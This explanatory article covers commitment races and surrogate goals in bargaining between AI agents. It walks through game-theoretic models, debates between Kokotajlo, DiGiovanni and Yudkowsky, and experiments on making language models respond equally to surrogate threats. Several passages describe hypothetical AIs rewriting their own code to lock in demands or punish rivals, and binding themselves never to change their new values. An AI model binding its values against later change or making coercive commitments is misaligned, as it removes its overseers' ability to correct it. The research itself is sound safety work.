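# Commitment races and the timing of surrogate goals

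## Threats, binding commitments and surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the makers of an AI agent give it so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target something harmless instead of what the makers value. A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, even though hasty commitments can trap them all in a conflict that none of them wanted. Both ideas belong to the study of bargaining between AI systems, which borrows heavily from the game theory of threats. Giving an agent a surrogate goal is itself a commitment, so the pressures of a commitment race affect when its makers choose to do it.

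### Threats and the game of Chicken

A threatener demands something of a target and announces that, if the target refuses, the threatener will do something that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. The last condition separates threats from ordinary harm. A competitor who opens a cheaper shop across the street hurts the existing shop, but he would have opened his shop anyway. A target that does what the threatener asks makes a concession. If the target refuses, the threatener either backs down or carries out the threat. Carrying it out is usually a waste for both, because the threatener spends resources on doing damage and still doesn't get what it demanded.

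The standard model of such standoffs is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can drive on or swerve. The payoffs below come from the version in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, leaving out an option that no sensible player would take. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 drives on | Driver 2 swerves |
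|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 drives on** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver does better to swerve if they expect the other to drive on (a payoff of 1 rather than −9), and to drive on if they expect the other to swerve (5 rather than 3). So there are two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur.

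Suppose that Driver 1 rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window where Driver 2 can see it. Driver 1 can no longer swerve, so Driver 2 must choose between 1 for swerving and −9 for crashing. Driver 2 swerves, and Driver 1 gets 5. Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, a step that binds an agent's later behaviour, and it works only because the other driver sees it in time. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, before either sees the other do it, they crash. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the same problem in an imaginary culture where people haggle by post and certain words make an offer final from the moment the writer signs the letter. If two such letters cross, both writers are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale.

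The drivers can fail to strike a deal because they disagree about what would happen without one. Suppose they could toss a coin over who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if each driver privately expects the other to give way, each expects 5 without the deal and turns it down. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this, whether or not it is true. Making either driver cleverer would not obviously resolve the disagreement.

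### How an AI system could bind itself

People are bad at making irrevocable commitments, such as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Most of the commitment devices Schelling catalogued are indirect. For example, a union leader stirs up the members before a wage negotiation so that he would lose his position if he settled for less. A government sends a negotiator whose terms only the legislature can change, after the legislature has adjourned. Schelling warned that such commitments are hard to establish and that neither side can be quite sure how strong they are.

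In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, partly because one can give an AI system any goals and change its source code. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, adds in its 2026 agenda that an AI system might send out subagents bound to instructions that other parties can audit. Such a subagent would be like Schelling's envoy with fixed and visible orders.

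The difference is probably one of degree. Oesterheld granted in the same interview that human organisations, such as the US Congress, also run on rules that outsiders can read, and he expected real dealings between AI systems to be fuzzy too. Still, altering code is a much more direct way to make a firm commitment than mobilising a union.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses "commitment" broadly, to include changes to an agent's values and decision rule. A surrogate goal is a commitment in this sense. Like other commitments, it changes what the agent will do later and works only if others know about it.

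### The 100-dollar threat

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build surrogate goals into language models. Their paper, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explains the idea with an example. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice, a rival, threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements against his business unless he retreats from the local market. She wants the market, and the advertisements are only a means of pressuring Bob to leave it.

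Bob responds by changing his agent so that, when making decisions, it gives as much weight to preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars as to preventing her from spending 100 dollars on the advertisements. Protecting Bob's business is the agent's original goal, and preventing the burning is its surrogate goal. Alice can now make a surrogate threat to burn 100 dollars unless Bob leaves the market. This threat would not sway an ordinary business, but it sways Bob's agent as much as the threat to run the advertisements did, and it would cost Alice the same to carry out.

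| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn the money |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives in** | Bob loses the market; Alice gains it and keeps her 100 dollars | Bob loses the market; Alice gains it and keeps her 100 dollars |
| **The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat** | Alice loses 100 dollars; the advertisements damage Bob's business | Alice loses 100 dollars; Bob loses nothing |

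When the agent gives in, Bob loses as much with the surrogate goal as without it. Baumann acknowledged in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the 2017 post that named the idea, that surrogate goals address the harm from threats that are carried out, and that the target may still lose resources to extortion. Bob gains only in the bottom right cell, where the agent has refused, Alice has burned her money, and Bob is unharmed. His agent counts the burning as a loss just as bad as the advertisements would have been, but that loss exists only under the goals Bob gave it. Alice fares the same in both columns.

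This accounting holds only if the agent gives in to the burning threat as often as it would have given in to the advertisement threat. If it resists the burning threat more often because the burning would hurt nobody it works for, Alice does better by going back to the advertisements.

Even if Bob gets the weights exactly right, Alice is indifferent between the two threats, so she may still choose the advertisements. Bob can give her a reason to prefer the other threat by making his agent somewhat less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this remedy but note that if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob has changed how his agent handles real threats, perhaps for the worse. They tested the version with equal weights, partly because it is harder to build. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the agent as caring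 "slightly more" about the new goal, which would also break the tie.

Alice must also believe all this. Baumann stressed that her choice of threat depends on what she thinks the agent cares about, so a surrogate goal that she takes for a ruse won't deflect her threats. Baumann found that disbelief does limited damage, because the agent still has its original goal and still responds to threats against it, so the outcome is at least no worse than it would have been without the change. This argument suits the version with equal weights. It is weaker if Bob has also told his agent to stand firm against the advertisements, since an unconvinced Alice then faces a more stubborn agent than before and may end up buying them.

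### Origins, and the step to safe Pareto improvements

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the center. Baumann credited him with the idea in the post that followed a year later. In that post's example, which is odder than Bob's, an agent that fears death threats acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, in the hope that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The object is deliberately odd so that it will hardly ever turn up and the new aversion will not disturb the agent's conduct when nobody is threatening it.

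Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently had a similar idea but thought it failed. By Baumann's account, Yudkowsky objected that the altered agent would really be averse to the sphere, and so would have a motive to adopt a further surrogate goal or to remove the aversion. Baumann answered that the agent would have to make a binding commitment not to change its new values. The need for such a commitment was therefore recognized in the earliest discussion of surrogate goals, though Baumann admitted that it is unclear how best to make one.

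Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the formal treatment in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Most proposed Pareto improvements rest on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If Bob pays Alice 10 dollars to go away, he gains only if she would otherwise have cost him more than that. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, so it doesn't depend on such a guess. This avoids the problem in Chicken, where two drivers could not agree on a deal because they disagreed about what would happen without one.

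In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which by default raises an army and then decides whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

The countries can do better by changing the commissions' instructions. Under the new instructions, neither commission may raise an army. A country that wants the desert sends only its leader to claim it, and each commission must treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war (−3), although the clash is harmless and really worth 1 to each country. The commissions therefore face a game with the same structure and payoffs as before. If they play it the same way, each outcome is as good for both countries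 as its counterpart in the old game, except the clash that replaces war, which is far better.

Nobody had to predict how often the commissions would clash, but one can calculate the gain in a particular case. The game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

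The guarantee that nobody ends up worse off assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption matters more. If a commission changed its demands because it expected no real war, it would no longer play the new game as it would have played the old one, and the guarantee would fail.

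*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) later widened the definition of an SPI to any transformation of the parties' strategies that leaves every party at least as well off as the original strategies would, whether or not anyone gives a delegate altered payoffs. Bob's surrogate goal belongs to the same family, but it differs in practice from the desert example. In that example, each country's instruction has to be conditional on the other country issuing the matching one, because a country that disarmed its commission alone would invite invasion. Bob can change his agent without Alice changing anything about herself, though she has to notice and believe the change.

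### The question of timing

Bob can act alone, so he can also choose when to act. The definition of an SPI doesn't cover this timing. It compares bargaining with the change to bargaining without it, and takes the parties' demands as given. But whoever sets those demands may already know that a surrogate goal will make any conflict less harmful.

One answer is to adopt the surrogate goal before any bargaining starts. Baumann suggested that an agent might adopt one before it considers moves that would hurt threateners, and the Center on Long-Term Risk writes that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if they come before every other bargaining commitment. The drawback, as in Chicken, is that Bob would have to fix what his agent cares about before he knows who will threaten it or what they will lose by doing so.

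He could instead wait until he knows more, but in the meantime somebody, possibly his own agent, may make a commitment that rules out the surrogate goal or removes Alice's reason to go along with it. Or he could adopt the goal conditionally, as the two countries do with their instructions, so that whether it takes effect, and in what form, depends on what Alice has committed to.

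## How agents come to race to commit, and whether they must

In a game of Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that the same pressure could lead advanced AI systems to make binding commitments before thinking through the consequences. The essay is short and informal, and he described its claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. Much of the debate since then has been about whether capable agents would make this mistake.

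### Why it pays to commit early

The argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent takes the less bad of two bad options even if somebody maliciously left it with only those two.

He calls these agents both cowards and bullies. They give in to credible threats, because once a threat has been made, giving in is usually better for them than resisting. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. In everyday life, reputation restrains both tendencies. A child who hands over his lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so he may fight back even when the money isn't worth a fight. Reputation matters less if the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, or if the agent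 doubts that anyone it meets later will know how it behaved.

When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets most of what it wants, because the other adjusts to that commitment. A threatener can commit to carrying out its threat, but its target can commit earlier to never giving in. Similarly, when two agents divide a resource, whichever makes a firm demand first leaves the other to choose between accepting the remainder and fighting.

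In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits "first" if it binds itself before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Suppose that Alice commits on Monday to taking most of a disputed market, and that Bob, who hasn't heard about it, makes the same commitment on Wednesday. On Thursday they find out about each other. Alice's two-day lead doesn't help her, because Bob has already bound himself by the time he hears of her commitment. Both committed "first", so they clash.

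An agent can also learn about a rival by reasoning about how the rival works, without receiving any message from it. This makes thinking risky, because the agent may work out that its rival will stand firm, and a consequentialist that knows this will yield. Kokotajlo considered the danger greatest in acausal bargaining, where parties that never communicate adjust their behaviour to what they can infer about each other. Bluffing is impossible there, because the other side is in effect reading the agent's thoughts, and the agent is under constant pressure to commit before it thinks further.

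An agent also has a reason to keep thinking, since it will make better commitments if it knows more. Kokotajlo claims that the race nevertheless makes agents commit much sooner than they otherwise would. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both do well if they let the pot grow, but each would rather take the larger share one turn before the other does. If they reason backwards from the last turn, the first player takes it immediately, when there is hardly anything in the pot.

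### Two definitions of bullying

A commitment race can end badly even if the agents aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One thinks a party bullies if it demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give it, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

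Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution is the division with the highest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. To see how they can differ, suppose that two AIs, A and B, must divide 100 units of a resource, that both get nothing if they fail to agree, and that B has no use for more than 50 units.

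| | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash solution** | 50 | 50 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** | about 67 | about 33 |

The first row follows because 50 times 50 is the highest product available. In the second row, each party gets two thirds of its maximum (100 for A and 50 for B). If A has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, A asks for 67 and B for 50, a total of 117 units. Each considers its own request fair and has bound itself to punish the other for bullying.

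One objection is that AIs clever enough to rewrite themselves would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that they might not be that clever when they commit, because committing before they finish thinking gives them an advantage in the race. He also considered the objection that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than a person, and may not believe that they live among powerful neighbours who will prey on them if they show weakness. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't credibly commit to doing it.

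### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs are negotiating over a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. The other AI can verify this only after a delay, called the verification lag. If both AIs lock in the demand during the lag, each discovers too late that the other has done the same, and their demands add up to 120% of the resource.

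A small game with invented payoffs illustrates how strong the temptation to commit can be. If both AIs wait, they split the resource evenly and each gets 50. If only one commits, the other sees the commitment in time and settles for 40, so the first gets 60. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, they fight and each gets −50.

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
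| **A commits** | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will commit. Committing is worth 60(1 − p) − 50p to A, or 60 − 110p. Waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p, or 50 − 10p. So A should commit only if p is below 0.1. The threshold is so low because A gains just 10 by committing if B waits, and loses 90 by committing if B commits too. (Cheaper conflict would raise the threshold, which will matter once surrogate goals enter the game.)

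In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI commits with probability 0.1, because neither then gains by changing its behaviour. Both wait 81% of the time, one commits alone 18%, and they fight 1%. Each has an expected payoff of 49, which is 1 less than if both could be trusted to wait. As in Chicken, there are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one AI always commits and the other always waits, so they never fight.

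The 1% risk of war depends on each AI correctly estimating how likely the other is to commit. If each instead puts the chance at 5%, it values committing at 54.5 and waiting at 49.5, so both commit and are certain to fight. Both can see afterwards that the fight was a waste, even though each had good odds by its own estimate when it committed.

### Commitment in bargaining theory

Schelling described the danger of simultaneous commitment mostly through examples, and Vincent Crawford modeled it formally in 1982. Crawford's bargainers decide, without seeing each other's decision, whether to try to commit to a demand. Each learns only afterward how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands are incompatible and both would lose too much by backing down, they make no deal. Rational bargainers can reach this impasse because neither knows, when it makes its demand, how firmly either of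 them will be committed.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, bargainers can make binding commitments at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen predict the bargainers' behavior by repeatedly discarding every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: one side takes the entire surplus, the other side takes it, or there is a high probability of conflict.

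If an attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q, a single outcome remains, and it leads to conflict with probability q². This is what one would expect if both sides always try to commit and their attempts succeed independently. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, the two sides would fight 81% of the time.

This is so much worse than the 1% in the illustrative game because the demand there was fixed at 60, so an AI that gave in still got 40 and had a lot to lose from a fight. If bargainers can choose how much to demand, a rival may demand nearly everything. Giving in then yields almost nothing, so the other side risks little by trying to commit as well, and it gains whenever the rival's attempt fails. The chance of failure can therefore make both sides more willing to try to commit.

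Not all models built around commitment predict conflict. In a newer model, from Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a bargainer's power to commit comes from the cost of making concessions, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. The model represents familiarity by ruling out any plan that the two would want to renegotiate. This result may be less reassuring for AI systems that have just met and that bound themselves, by changing their code, before they could get to know each other.

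### Updateless agents

A common reply to Kokotajlo is that a good enough reasoner has no need to hurry. The usual proposal is that it would use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its particular situation. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he gives you 1,000 dollars, provided he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of 1,000 minus half of 100, or 450 dollars. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, but an updateless agent still pays because that was the better policy before the toss.

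An agent of this kind can learn about a rival's commitment without being forced to give in to it. It asks what policy towards such commitments would have looked best before it learned of this one, and stands firm if that policy says to. So it seems able to take its time studying its rivals and then act as if it had made a wise commitment at the start.

Kokotajlo saw updatelessness as part of the problem. He wrote that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, and that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. They still have to decide how much to think before they do. When he came across the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he'd had no way of binding himself to it.

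*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023) grants that updatelessness could prevent one kind of mistake. An agent might pick a rule for fair bargaining only because it hadn't thought of the alternatives. If the agent is updateless and "open-minded", it can correct this later by asking what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. That might save the two AIs with different definitions of bullying, at least if their disagreement came from an oversight.

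Deliberately keeping each agent's demand independent of the other's doesn't help, and DiGiovanni considers this the fundamental problem. If an agent's demand depends on its rival's, the rival can influence it. Two updateless agents will both avoid this, so they are back to playing simultaneous Chicken, as if neither could see the other. Each stands firm if it expected, before learning anything, that the other would probably give way, and nothing guarantees that these prior expectations agree.

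In the game with the 60% demands, suppose both AIs are updateless and each starts with a prior probability of 5% that the other will commit. Each adopts the policy of committing. They may then study each other for years and learn exactly what is going to happen, but neither will change its mind, because its policy is to ignore such discoveries. Updatelessness removes the need to commit quickly, but the problem now comes from the agents' priors, and they can disagree just as badly about those.

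An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, a rival can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent is ignoring the information. The agent must therefore weigh the benefit of using each kind of information against the risk of being exploited, with whatever beliefs it has at the time. If it has barely thought about commitment races, those beliefs are unlikely to be good enough to do this well.

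Defenders of updatelessness object that this makes the theory sound like a fear of knowledge, when an updateless agent can learn anything without harm. They are right about learning, but the harm comes from the policy. Two agents can each choose a policy that seems sensible to them and still knowingly end up in conflict.

DiGiovanni also sees two big assumptions on the practical side. The first is that the agent would reason in an updateless way at the critical moment, even though ordinary reasoning, which responds to new information, serves it well nearly everywhere else. The second is that it could convince others that it was doing so.

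### Making threats unprofitable

Agents can also avoid a commitment race by responding to unfair demands so that nobody profits from making them. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The responder considers 5 dollars each to be fair. If the proposer asks to keep 6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he expects slightly less than 5 on average. If he asks to keep 9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and his average is again slightly less than 5. He therefore does best by proposing an even split. She still accepts either unfair offer more than half the time, so both players expect more money from such an offer than if she always refused it.

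The same trick works in the 60% game if an AI that waited can still choose to fight after learning that its rival has committed. A committed rival gets 60 if the AI gives in and −50 if it fights. If the AI gives in slightly less than ten times in eleven, the rival expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to wait. Against a rival that has committed anyway, this policy lowers the AI's own expected payoff from 40 to about 32. The policy is meant to deter rivals that know about it from committing.

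Yudkowsky has defended policies of this sort. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an apparently committed opponent. Kokotajlo could partly agree, because an agent that would rather fight than reward a bully isn't a consequentialist under his narrow definition. In the discussion of his essay, he accepted that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases safely. He was less sure that the AIs people actually build would do so, because their makers might draw on textbook accounts of rationality, on which an agent should make the best response to whatever its opponent does.

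DiGiovanni goes further and doubts that even having the policy would be enough. The policy deters a rival that chooses its demand in response to it, but the rival may refuse to do so for the same reason that the agent refuses to let its own choice depend on the rival's, which is fear of exploitation. If the rival expects most agents to comply with unconditional demands, it may commit to one without finding out whether this agent will. By the time it discovers its mistake, it cannot withdraw the demand, and the agent must either give in or fight.

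DiGiovanni finds it implausible that all sufficiently capable agents will arrive at the same fair policy, which would rule out such a rival. Agents may face high-stakes negotiations well before they are extremely capable, especially if they are racing. Two agents with the same decision theory as their ideal can also model a negotiation differently or weigh evidence differently. Experience need not teach them the same lesson either, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, and they may have met different opponents.

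Greater intelligence helps with many other failures of cooperation. If two agents want the same outcome but distrust each other, each can promise to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same promise, and agents that can read each other's code could make such promises credible. In Chicken, however, the two agents want different outcomes. DiGiovanni points out that this problem comes from other agents rather than from nature, and that there is no obvious guarantee that greater capabilities will solve it.

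Yudkowsky also proposed a way to bargain when the two sides have different ideas of fairness. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair. If the other side won't accept this, that side offers a series of outcomes that are progressively worse for itself and also slightly worse for the other side. The two should reach a deal between their starting points that wastes a little but is far better than a fight, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

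According to DiGiovanni, the trouble is getting both sides to agree to the procedure. For example, a misaligned AI called Clippy might be confident that its well-meaning counterpart, Friendly, would otherwise back down. Clippy suspects that Friendly will demand more once it knows that they won't have a costly fight, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand. But to believe this, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is much harder than verifying what an agent has committed to.

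### The case that races are easy to solve

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, is the most confident statement of the optimistic view (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It accepts that agents gain by committing before they have seen each other's commitments, but denies that this puts them under much time pressure. On this view, an agent can take its time to work out a sensible demand, commit to it, and only then simulate the other side. The only other deadline, which is remote, is that the agent mustn't do so much computation that its rivals can no longer work out what it has decided.

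Some thought experiments include agents that win by committing instantly, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. The post dismisses such agents as either too stupid to have any power or made by a cleverer agent, in which case one should bargain with the maker and ignore the rock.

It also proposes a way to soften the clash if two demands overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The sides start with half the pie each and destroy some of each other's share in turn, until both have 47%. This wastes 6% of the pie, which is unpleasant but much less bad than a war. The extra punishment discourages excessive demands. If each side merely cut the other back to 49%, a party could demand 70% at no risk to itself, on the off chance that the other had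 asked for only 30%.

This works less well the larger the overlap. Under the same rule, if both sides demand 60%, each gets 20% and 60% of the pie is lost. If both demand two thirds, nothing is left. According to the post, superintelligent agents will anticipate each other's biases and guess well enough to keep the overlap small. This is close to assuming that their priors agree.

Within days, in a note dated 13 April, the author conceded that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. By 16 April the author had found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. This seems like a pure improvement, because the agent avoids fighting such rivals without encouraging anyone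 to become one. The exception excludes those who acted on knowledge of it. But if agents reason this way, those that commit early and in ignorance win after all, so the race to commit returns. The remaining hope for the proposal was that graded punishment would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

Neither Kokotajlo nor DiGiovanni thinks war between AIs is the likely outcome. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be normal, because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The danger is greatest early on, when an AI system may be powerful enough to enter a high-stakes negotiation but still bad at bargaining. Its developers could also make the mistake of fixing its commitments before anyone, including the system itself, understands what it will face.

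## Why deflecting a threat differs from committing to refuse it

An agent that expects threats can commit to refusing them all, or it can adopt a surrogate goal and keep giving in about as often as before. A commitment to refuse makes the threatener worse off, and she can avoid that loss by committing first. A well-made surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, so it gives her no new reason to commit first.

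### Refusing

Some invented numbers for Bob's quarrel with Alice illustrate the difference. Suppose that the market she wants is worth 30 to each of them, and that the advertisements would cost her 10 and do Bob 100 of harm. Bob's agent can't be sure that she means it, and gives in 60% of the time. If it refuses, she always runs the advertisements. In general, a threatener who always follows through expects

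qD − (1 − q)k

where D is the demand, q the chance that the target concedes, and k the cost of carrying out the threat. For Alice this comes to 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14. Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58.

If Bob visibly commits his agent to never giving in, q drops to 0 and Alice would lose 10 by making a threat. She doesn't make one, so Bob loses nothing and Alice gets 0 instead of 14. But Alice can also commit to running the advertisements unless Bob leaves. If his agent learns of this while it is still free to choose, it will give up 30 to avoid losing 100. In the table, the first number in each cell is Bob's payoff.

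| | Alice has not bound herself | Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's agent is free to give in** | −58, 14 | −30, 30 |
| **Bob's agent must refuse** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |

This is a game of Chicken. If Alice expects Bob to do nothing, she gains 16 by committing herself (30 instead of 14). If she expects him to commit to refusing as soon as he can, she gains 30 by committing before he does (30 instead of 0), so his plan to refuse nearly doubles her incentive to commit early.

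### Deflecting

Now suppose that Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal instead. The agent gives in 60% of the time when Alice threatens to burn money, just as it did with the advertisements, but carrying out this threat costs her only 9. She expects 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 9 = 14.4, which beats 14, so she switches to the surrogate threat. Bob's expected loss falls from 58 to 18, because he still loses the market 60% of the time but a refusal no longer hurts him.

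Alice can still get 30 by binding herself before the agent decides. This would gain her 15.6 over her new payoff, compared with 16 before, so Bob's surrogate goal doesn't make her keener to go first. She would prefer him to adopt it before she chooses her threat, because it saves her a little money. The underlying reason, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, is that surrogate goals don't harm the other player, unlike a commitment never to give in.

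Bob does have a reason to adopt the surrogate goal early. If Alice commits to running the advertisements before she hears of the goal, it can't deflect that threat. But she gains nothing by committing before he adopts it, so his moving early gives her no reason to move earlier. One common objection to early commitments is that they push everyone else to commit even earlier, and this objection therefore has little force against a surrogate goal of this kind.

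Another objection is that whoever commits early does so in ignorance. This objection is also weaker here because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Bob doesn't have to assess the bargaining position. The surrogate goal helps him whether his agent would have given in 60% of the time or 90%. He does need to know how the costs of the two threats compare, which can be difficult.

### Threatener-neutrality

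In a 2017 post, Baumann classified changes to an agent's goals by whether they make threats against the agent more attractive (threatener-friendly), less attractive (threatener-hostile), or neither (threatener-neutral). Committing to refuse threats is threatener-hostile, whereas Baumann argued that a surrogate goal should be as close to threatener-neutral as possible.

He worried that threateners may punish agents for making hostile changes, to discourage the practice. They would aim the punishment at the agent's original goal, because that is all the agent cares about while it is still deciding whether to change. He therefore suggested that the agent adopt a surrogate goal before considering any hostile measures, so that threateners already have a harmless goal to aim at when it does. He left open whether such measures might be worth taking.

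However, if Alice expects Bob to adopt a surrogate goal and then commit to refusing, she will treat the surrogate goal as the first step towards losing her 14 and will want to act before he commits. A surrogate goal is therefore neutral only if the agent's later conduct is also neutral.

A friendly change is undesirable because it helps extortionists. Baumann's platinum sphere could easily have this effect, since death threats are illegal and making a sphere isn't. How easy the surrogate goal is to threaten, relative to the original, can also change over time. Better mining could make spheres cheap, or other industries could use up the platinum, and some threateners will have easier access to it than others. Baumann proposes a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original. Burning money does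 some of this automatically, because a dollar burned costs Alice the same as a dollar spent on advertisements, whatever happens to prices.

### Concession equivalence

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, turns this requirement into a condition on how the target behaves. It defines a target as concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that costs the threatener very slightly more to carry out. The general version allows any ratio between the two costs, such as the 10 to 9 ratio in the example. The target doesn't strictly need a new desire, since a policy of responding this way is enough.

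The small discount on the surrogate threat gives the threatener a reason to choose it over the real one. Unlike making the agent more stubborn about the advertisements, the discount doesn't change how the agent responds to real threats. In principle the discount can be tiny. Baumann wrote in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an "infinitesimally small concession" would be enough if neither side had private information.

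The discount might also tempt Alice to demand more, since she now loses less if the agent refuses. DiGiovanni expects at most a very small increase, proportional to the reduction in her loss. Suppose that, for demands near 30, each extra unit makes the agent 1.5 percentage points less likely to give in. Alice's best demand is then 30 if she loses 10 by carrying out the threat, and 30.5 if she loses 9.

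Concession equivalence alone doesn't guarantee neutrality. An agent that refuses every threat satisfies the definition, because it treats real and surrogate threats alike, even though it is as hostile to threateners as an agent can be. DiGiovanni's argument that a concession-equivalent policy is an SPI assumes that everything else stays fixed, including how often the agent gives in to real threats. In preliminary experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models seemed inclined never to give in. A surrogate goal would have been easy to implement in such a model, so they rewrote the prompt to get more varied behaviour.

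They then measured how closely models could match the two responses. Each of their 101 scenarios came with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and they sampled each model's answer 20 times. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt and asking the model to adopt one worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a procedure with three separate queries both worked much better. In the first query, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrites any such threat as the ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the rewritten version. The third query doesn't mention that the real threat was to burn money. With that information, the model might be less likely to give in, since nobody would be harmed.

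How close the match must be depends on the discount. The paper notes that a mean squared error of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points in how often the agent gives in. A gap of that size would matter to Alice. If burning money costs her 9, she prefers the surrogate threat only if she expects it to succeed at least 59% of the time. If she expected it to succeed 57% of the time, she would go back to the advertisements unless burning money cost her less than about 7. At 50%, it would have to cost her less than 2. DiGiovanni allows for larger discounts to compensate threateners for the risk that the agent won't take a surrogate threat as seriously as a real one.

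### The price of an attractive target

Large discounts make Bob a better target. Suppose Alice loses 16 in preparation and reputation whenever she makes a threat. She would leave Bob alone if the threat were worth 14 or 14.4 to her. If she lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, making it would be worth 18 to her and she would go ahead. Bob would then expect to lose 18, when he would otherwise have lost nothing.

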